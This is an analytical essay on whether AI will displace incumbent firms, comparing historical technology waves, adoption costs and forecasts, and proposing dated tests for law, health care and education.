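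A simplified example shows why prices would fall so early. Suppose all listed firms together earn $100 billion a year and investors require a return of 8 percent, so the firms are worth $1,250 billion. Investors then learn that, ten years from now, new companies will take 60 percent of the profits. The listed firms' value falls at once to

100 × 6.71 + (40/0.08) × 0.463 ≈ $903 billion,

where 6.71 is the present value of a dollar a year for ten years and 0.463 is the present value of a dollar received in ten years. The stock market drops 28 percent while profits stay the same for a decade. The missing $347 billion still exists as the value of the newcomers' future profits, but nobody can buy it because those companies have not yet issued shares.

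The theory also predicts that the old firms' shares will stay cheap and that the market will recover as new firms list. Much of the later rise did come from companies that listed after the crash. Microsoft, for example, was founded in 1975 and went public in 1986.

Oil is the obvious rival explanation for the fall in share prices. Arab producers began their embargo in October 1973, and the price of crude roughly quadrupled within months. The timing supports this explanation, because more than four-fifths of the fall came after the embargo began. The S&P 500 stood at about 120 in January 1973, 111 just before the embargo and 62 a year later. There was also high inflation and a deep recession in the same period.

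Jovanovic objects that industries using a lot of oil did no worse than others. Economists have since disagreed about how much of the fall in share prices oil could explain. Wei (2003), in *Energy, the Stock Market, and the Putty-Clay Investment Model*, found that higher energy prices accounted for very little of it. Alpanda and Peralta-Alva (2010), in *Oil Crisis, Energy-Saving Technological Change and the Stock Market Crash of 1973–74*, argued that higher energy prices made existing machinery obsolete by pushing firms towards equipment that used less energy. Their model produces a 24 percent fall in share values, about half the drop they set out to explain. Oil and information technology may both have contributed, and the embargo makes it hard to believe that computers caused the whole crash.

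If Hobijn and Jovanovic's reading applies to 2026, software companies' growing sales don't show that they are safe. Their revenue could hold up for years, but their shares would never fully recover, and the gains would go to firms that were not yet on the stock market. The last part fits fairly well, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had listed its shares when software share prices fell in February.

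But investors in 2026 had an easier task than those of 1973, who would have had to predict the success of companies that did not yet exist. Anthropic already had billions of dollars in revenue, and private investors valued it at $380 billion that February. Some incumbents also owned part of the companies that might replace them. Microsoft held about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, so if profits shifted to the AI companies, some of the money would still go to the older firms' shareholders.

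The 2026 falls could also have other causes, such as high initial share prices, delayed contracts and budgets diverted to equipment. Contract renewals over the next two or three years should help distinguish between these explanations. If customers renew for fewer users or demand much lower prices even after their budgets recover, AI is more likely to be the cause. If they renew at full size, investors probably overreacted, as they would have in 1973 if oil was the main reason for that crash.

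## Whether the earlier pattern predicts AI's effect on other sectors

In most of the earlier cases, established firms kept their position for more than a decade after a workable alternative became available, but makers of 8-inch disk drives lost their position in about six years. Chegg and Stack Overflow lost most of their business within three years of ChatGPT's release, while Google's search revenue has kept growing.

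The table dates each loss by its clearest sign, which may be revenue, market share or a bankruptcy, so differences of two or three years mean little.

| Incumbents | Alternative first available | Peak | Loss of position | Years | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM in computers | 1965 (PDP-8) | 1990 | 1991, first annual loss | 26 | Leader replaced |
| Minicomputer makers | 1981 (IBM PC) | 1989 (Wang), 1996 (DEC) | 1992 (Wang), 1998 (DEC) | 11–17 | Leaders replaced |
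| 8-inch disk drive makers | 1980 (5.25-inch drive) | Early 1980s | 1985–86 | 5–6 | Leaders replaced |
| AT&T in long distance | 1975 (MCI's Execunet) | About 1998, by revenue | 1996, share below half | 21 | Leader replaced, slowly |
| Telephone exchange makers | 1976 (digital exchanges) | – | None for most large makers | – | Leaders stronger |
| Lucent and Nortel | Mid-1980s (Cisco's routers) | 1999–2000 | 2001–02 | About 16 | Shrank with the industry |
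| Newspapers | 1996 (Craigslist's website) | 2000, after inflation | 2009, over half of advertising gone | 13 | Shrank with the industry |
| Record companies | 1999 (Napster) | 1999 | 2014, two-thirds of revenue gone | 15 | Revenue fell, shares held |
| Sears and Kmart | 1962 (Walmart's first store) | 1980s | About 1991 | 29 | Leaders replaced |
| Large banks | 1977 (Citibank's cash machines) | – | None | – | Leaders stronger |
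| Chegg | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2021 | 2025, over half of revenue gone | About 3 | Shrank with the industry |
| Stack Overflow | 2022 (ChatGPT) | 2014 | 2024, over three-quarters of questions gone | 2 | Shrank with the industry |
| Google in search | 2022 (ChatGPT) | – | None in revenue | – | Stronger so far |
| Call centres and business software | 2022 (ChatGPT) | – | Small or none | – | Too early |

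### Fast and slow losses

Established companies lost market position fastest where each customer could leave independently. Students could leave Chegg this way, and a computer maker could choose a different supplier's disk drive for its next model, but a bank whose programs tied it to IBM could not leave so freely.

Easy switching did not by itself make newspapers' decline fast. Anyone could post a classified advertisement on Craigslist, yet newspapers took 13 years to lose half their advertising, partly because Craigslist opened city by city and many readers were not yet online. ChatGPT, by contrast, almost immediately reached every country with an internet connection, except those that blocked it.

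New firms replaced the leaders mainly in industries that supplied the technology. Sears and Kmart are the clearest exception, but they lost to another retailer that used computers better. The main danger to a company that uses AI rather than supplying it may therefore be a competitor in its own industry. For example, another supermarket that uses AI well is probably a bigger threat to a supermarket than OpenAI is.

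Complementary assets helped when customers still needed them after switching to the new technology, as Spotify's listeners needed the record companies' songs.

Regulation delayed some established companies' losses and then accelerated them, as it did for AT&T in long-distance service, so a company that depends on a rule can look secure until the rule changes.

### Why famous failures mislead

Most books on disruption start with companies that failed and look back for the technology responsible. They rarely cover the companies that coped, so they can't show how likely failure was. Suppose a new technology reaches 400 leading firms and brings down 40. A writer who picks the 20 best-known failures will find that all of them faced the technology, but can't tell from those cases that the risk was 10 percent.

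Leaders also lose their places when no great technology arrives. If 10 percent drop out of the top four every four years, as in Bessen's recent figures for American industry, then over 20 years

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41 percent

of them are gone. At the 20 percent rate of around 2000, it would be 67 percent. Anyone who looks at the two decades after an invention will therefore find plenty of fallen leaders, and only the losses above the normal rate count as evidence against the invention.

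The recent cases are also biased toward fast losses, because ChatGPT is four years old and every loss it has caused must have taken four years or less. If AI eventually displaces the leaders of 20 industries, one a year, then after four years four leaders will have fallen, in an average of 2.5 years. The average for all 20 will be 10.5 years. Chegg's case shows that AI can displace a firm in three years, but comparing that with IBM's 26 greatly exaggerates how much faster the typical loss has become.

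### The forecast as three premises

The forecast that AI will do to other industries what computing did to its own depends on three claims:

1. In earlier computing waves, incumbents usually lost their position.
2. AI resembles those waves in the features that caused the losses.
3. Other sectors resemble the industries where the losses happened.

If each of the three claims had a 70 percent chance of being true, and they were independent, the chance that all three are true would be about 34 percent. Incumbents could still be at risk if one of the claims is false. For example, if AI turns out to be far more powerful than the personal computer, the second claim is false and established firms are in more danger than the history suggests. People who call AI unprecedented therefore can't also use earlier computing waves to predict its effects.

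Earlier computing waves displaced most established computing suppliers. Sixteen of the seventeen firms that made disk drives in 1976 were gone by 1995. The evidence for the rest of the economy is thinner. The broadest comes from *AI and the Two Margins of Work* by Esposito and Zhang (2026), who both work at the AI company micro1. Using census records, they found that American firms founded in 1978 or later had 42 percent of payroll jobs by 1998. In 43 of 84 industries, firms dating from 1977 or later had more than 40 percent of the jobs, so new employers were not confined to technology.

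New firms appear every year, however, and a restaurant that opened in 1985 did not necessarily take business from McDonald's. A better test is whether older firms did worse in industries more exposed to automation. Esposito and Zhang measured that exposure from patents and the mix of occupations. In 1982, each additional standard deviation of exposure was associated with lower employment at older firms, by 5 percent of the industry's 1978 jobs. Newer firms had offset little of that loss. By 1998 the estimated loss at older firms was 9 percent and the estimated gain at newer ones was 6 percent, but both margins of error were larger than the estimates.

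Incumbents in exposed industries probably shrank early in the personal computer era, but whether newcomers later replaced them is much less clear. The same method shows no such pattern for AI in job records up to the first quarter of 2026. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this result for a technology that spreads gradually, but that the same result would also appear if AI had no effect on payrolls.

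### Forty years to electrify a factory

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, is the best-known argument for expecting slow change. Edison invented his light bulb in 1879. Deming, Ong and Summers, citing David's work in *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market* (2024), write that only 3 percent of American homes had electric light twenty years later, and that only half of factory capacity was electric by the early 1920s.

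David's explanation was that factory owners already had working buildings designed for steam. Many first installed one large motor to turn the old shafts, which saved little. The large savings came from putting a motor on each machine in a building designed for it. Replacing a factory before it wears out saves money only if the full cost of the new one, including construction, is less than the running cost of the old one. If factories last 40 years and owners replace the same number each year, half are still old after 20 years.

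Farming changed even more slowly. Steam-powered machines existed in the early 1800s, but American farmers did not start threshing with steam engines until the 1860s, and they finished mechanising after petrol tractors arrived around 1920.

Deming and colleagues also measured how quickly the mix of American occupations changed. The years from 1990 to 2017, which include most of the internet's growth, were the most stable since 1880. Leading computing firms could lose their position while most people kept doing much the same kinds of work. Retail sales jobs were one exception, falling by 25 percent in the decade to 2023 as people bought online.

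Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish four steps: inventing better models, building products, deciding to use them, and reorganising work around them. Models can improve very fast without speeding up the reorganisation of work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the largest economic effects to take decades.

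One of their examples is a program that Epic, the American medical records company, built to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. They also note that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but it assisted with at most 3.5 percent of working hours.

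The last steps matter because they can take most of the time. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to change a procedure: one for the model, two for the product, and seven for approval, contracts and training. If AI makes the first two steps ten times faster, the total falls only to 7.3 years. If it also halves the seven, the total falls to 3.8. People who expect AI's effects to take decades and people who expect them within a few years disagree largely about how much the last steps can be shortened.

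### What electric motors did not have

Most office workers can use a chatbot in their existing building with equipment they already have, whereas a factory owner switching to electricity had to buy motors, wiring and a connection to a power station. AI therefore avoids the delay David described for a good deal of work, though not for work in operating theatres or warehouses.

AI can also do some of the work of adapting a company to it, which a motor could not do for a factory. A coding agent can connect two databases, translate an old program or write the training manual, which could shorten the seven years in the example. The obstacle is that much of an organisation's knowledge is in people's heads. Thoresson (2025), in *AI's Uneven Arrival*, summarises the technology analyst Ben Thompson's view that agents in an established company have to replace people whose knowledge nobody has written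 down.

The price of AI is also falling much faster than the price of personal computers did in the 1990s. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, or 92 percent. Personal computers of a given quality fell in price by roughly a third a year.

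Other estimates vary a lot. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that costs fall 5- to 10-fold a year, and cites earlier work in which the cost of solving problems fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test but only 3.2-fold on a harder one. Epoch AI had earlier found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Even the low estimates are much faster than any fall in the cost of computing hardware.

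Capable AI models can soon run cheaply on ordinary computers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind the leading models.

But the price of computing matters less when a person has to check the work. In Esposito and Zhang's model, a firm uses AI when the cost of computing plus the cost of human review and correction is below the cost of a person doing the whole task. Suppose an hour-long task costs $60 in wages, the AI costs $13 to run, and a person needs half an hour to check its work. Using the AI then costs $43. If computing falls to $1 a year later, the total falls to $31. Cheaper computing can then save at most another $1, because the other $30 pays for review.

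Anthony quotes an estimate by Jim Wilson of Accenture that companies should expect to spend six dollars on the human side of organisational change for every dollar on technology. Accenture sells help with such change, so the estimate may be high. If it is right, making the technology free would cut the total cost by only a seventh.

Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore accept every figure on falling prices and still expect slow change in hospitals. Lower prices matter most where nobody checks the output, as when a student copies a homework answer. For other tasks, the time people spend on review is the more useful figure to track.

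### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to progress more slowly than it did. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The public and superforecasters, people with strong records on other questions, were the furthest off. AI experts came closer but still underestimated progress, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

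Todd was more bullish than most and had predicted that models would score 32 percent on FrontierMath, a test of very difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026. They reached 94 percent by September.

Todd's revenue figures are stronger evidence against slow change than the mathematics test, because revenue measures what customers buy. The test measures capability, which defenders of slow change can accept is improving quickly. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion a year in revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Adoption has also been faster than expected.

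Still, $100 billion is about a third of one percent of American GDP, and part of it comes from other countries. None of this shows whether an established law firm or hospital lost its position. It is good evidence that forecasts based on past technologies have been too cautious about AI itself, but weaker evidence about the industries that use AI.

Epoch AI has tried to measure the gap between AI's test scores and its ability to complete real work. In February 2026, Epoch researcher Anson Ho gave AI some of his own tasks. It failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. Epoch then built a larger set of tasks from its regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6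 Astra, averaged 65 percent in October.

Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of both. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65 percent, and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more. None of the six met the employee standard on any task. In research, they reused existing ideas, settled for first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which matters if AI is to take over the checking.

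A model that scores 82 percent can be worth much less than 82 percent of an employee. If the missing 18 percent is a wrong conclusion, someone has to redo the analysis to find it. But Epoch's work is harder than most office work, and two Claude models matched a paid contractor at analysing a data centre. For a company that buys contractors' work, that result matters more than the average.

### Established firms or newcomers

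In *Old Moats for New Models* (2024), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Krieger and Abhishek Nagaraj apply Teece's ideas to the companies that build AI and argue that incumbents have the advantage. Knowledge of how to build a model leaks quickly, so profit should go to whoever controls complementary assets such as computing power, data and distribution. They expected a few large companies to keep newcomers in a subordinate role.

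This was half right. OpenAI and Anthropic are hardly subordinate, since they have more revenue than most large software companies. But both rent much of their computing power from Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which also own shares in one or the other. Anthony adds that those companies can easily copy the laboratories' business models, and doubts that the laboratories will survive as independent firms unless they find new business models.

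The best evidence on firms that use AI predates ChatGPT. *Artificial Intelligence, Firm Growth, and Product Innovation* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2024) used résumés and job advertisements from 2010 to 2018 to count employees with AI skills. Firms that hired more of these employees grew faster, mainly by introducing new products, and the gains went mostly to large firms. In those years, a company needed its own specialists and plenty of its own data to use AI. A firm of ten people can now rent a better model than any of those companies had, so the result may not apply today.

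Cohen (2024), in *AI startups require new strategies*, thinks start-ups are in a weaker position than they were in the internet and mobile waves, because they lack many of the advantages they then used against incumbents. Start-ups also still face the usual barriers of brand, trust, distribution and cash. Zeytoon-Nejad (2026), in *AI and the Economy*, also expects scale and data to favour dominant firms, but the argument is theoretical.

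In *Autonomy and Innovation* (2026), Thompson expects the opposite in the long run. He starts from computer security, where attackers and defenders need the same skills but incentives favour the attacker. He thinks the same dynamic will limit incumbents and help start-ups. For example, a new insurer with no customers loses little if its AI agent makes a foolish mistake, while an old one could lose its reputation or its licence. IBM's mainframe division objected to the PCjr's keyboard for much the same reason.

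*Agents Over Bubbles*, a summary of another of Thompson's articles, adds that small firms built around AI from the start will undercut larger ones on cost. OODA Loop's *How Agentic AI Supercharges Startups and Threatens Incumbents* likewise describes teams of agents working as digital colleagues. Neither cites an industry where such firms have overtaken the leaders.

So far, large firms have adopted AI more widely.

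| EU firms using AI | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 10–49 employees | 11% | 17% |
| 50–249 employees | 21% | 30% |
| 250 or more employees | 41% | 55% |

According to Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, the gap in AI use between large and small firms widened from 30 to 38 percentage points, although use grew proportionally faster among small firms. In the US Census Bureau's business survey for the winter of 2025–26, about 18 percent of firms used AI. These firms employed roughly a third of workers, so they must be larger than average.

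Adoption figures are weak evidence for or against Thompson's argument, though. A bank where one department tries a chatbot counts as a user, just like a company that runs on agents. Eurostat also leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and an AI-based start-up would begin at that size. Esposito and Zhang cite studies in which business formation rose 10 to 20 percent in industries where AI makes founding a company easier. Those studies measure applications and registrations, but many registered businesses never hire anyone.

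Each side may be right about different industries. A cheap newcomer has a good chance if customers can judge the result themselves and leave freely. But an established firm can adopt the same AI models and keep customers who need a trusted name or a company they can hold liable.

### Law

*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposes testing whether AI is an ordinary technology by whether law and education adapt to it within years or are overwhelmed by it within months. The paper doesn't specify what would count as being overwhelmed, so the predictions below use specific measures and a date, the end of 2031. The thresholds are judgements, but without them it would be hard to show that a prediction was wrong.

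Law firms have some protection from AI, even though it can produce text such as contracts and case summaries. In most American states only lawyers may own a law firm, courts hold a lawyer responsible for every filing, and big clients pay partly to have someone to blame if the work is wrong. But a large company's own lawyers can check a contract written by AI, and they can stop sending that work to outside firms without anyone's permission.

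If the ownership and liability rules stay in place, routine work should move from law firms to their clients' own legal departments, while the largest firms keep their rank. As with the record companies, revenue from some services would fall but market shares would hold. Firms that bill by the hour also have the usual reason to delay adopting AI, since they earn half as much from a task that takes half as long.

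Rankings of American law firms by revenue can test the prediction. If leaders drop out at Bessen's recent rate of 10 percent in four years, two or three of the 20 largest firms should leave the group in five years. At that rate, six or more would leave by chance only about 3 percent of the time. The prediction is therefore wrong if at least six of today's top 20, including some of the top ten, drop out by the end of 2031 for reasons other than mergers while the rules stand. The test includes the top ten because firms near the bottom of the list change places easily.

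If more places open their legal markets, newcomers will probably start with small, standard cases that lawyers find unprofitable. England has gone furthest in opening its market. In May 2025 its regulator authorised Garfield.Law, which uses AI to help businesses recover small debts. Arizona has let non-lawyers own law firms since 2021. If neither place has a sizeable AI-based law firm by 2031, ownership rules were not the main obstacle to such firms.

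### Health care

A patient can ask a chatbot about a rash without anyone's approval, but in most places cannot get a prescription from one. Doctors hold the licences, insurers decide what to pay for, and hospitals own the records and the equipment. Their position resembles AT&T's before 1984 more than Chegg's.

Regulatory approval has not been enough to bring medical AI devices into wide use. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) examines billions of American claims from 2018 to 2023. Regulators had cleared hundreds of AI devices by then, but only two kinds of AI procedure appeared more than 10,000 times, one for heart disease and one for diabetic eye disease. Hospitals also use AI without billing for it separately, so the claims undercount its use.

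As long as the law requires a clinician to sign prescriptions and orders, the big hospital groups will probably keep their market share and buy AI through the companies that run their record systems. This prediction fails if primary-care visits per person fall by at least 10% by 2031 in states that keep the signature rule, without a matching drop in insurance coverage or the number of doctors. That would mean patients had found a substitute the rule didn't cover.

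In January 2026 Utah began testing what happens without the rule, in a pilot where an AI system from Doctronic renews some common prescriptions and doctors check an initial batch for each class of drug. If other states follow and insurers pay for AI renewals, telemedicine companies that mostly issue repeat prescriptions should be the first to lose business, and should lose it quickly, because their customers can leave as easily as Chegg's could. If most states allow AI renewals by 2029 and those companies are still growing in 2031, the comparison with Chegg was a bad one.

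Anthony suggests looking in poorer countries, where the alternative to AI is no doctor at all. That would be indirect entry. An AI service could grow there for years without taking patients from American hospitals, but those hospitals would be wrong to conclude that they were safe.

### Education

Schools and universities sell teaching together with a qualification. AI can already do much of the teaching, and students can switch to it on their own, which is why Chegg fell so fast. But AI cannot award a degree that employers recognise.

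Makrehchi's test gives a mixed result for education. Chatbots made take-home essays unreliable as exams within months, and teachers are still working out replacements, but students have kept enrolling.

If employers continue to ask for degrees, private tutoring firms and textbook publishers should lose revenue while well-known universities keep their applicants. The share of American high school graduates who go straight to college, about 62 percent in 2022, is a better measure of this than total enrolment, because the number of graduates is falling from a peak around 2025 for demographic reasons. If that share falls below 50 percent by 2031 while employers' requirements stay the same, the degree will have protected universities less than expected.

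Employers could also change first. If large companies start hiring based on tests or work samples, universities will lose the protection they get from employers' demand for degrees. The least selective universities should suffer most because their reputations help graduates least. This prediction would be wrong if employers widely dropped degree requirements and the least selective universities still filled their places.
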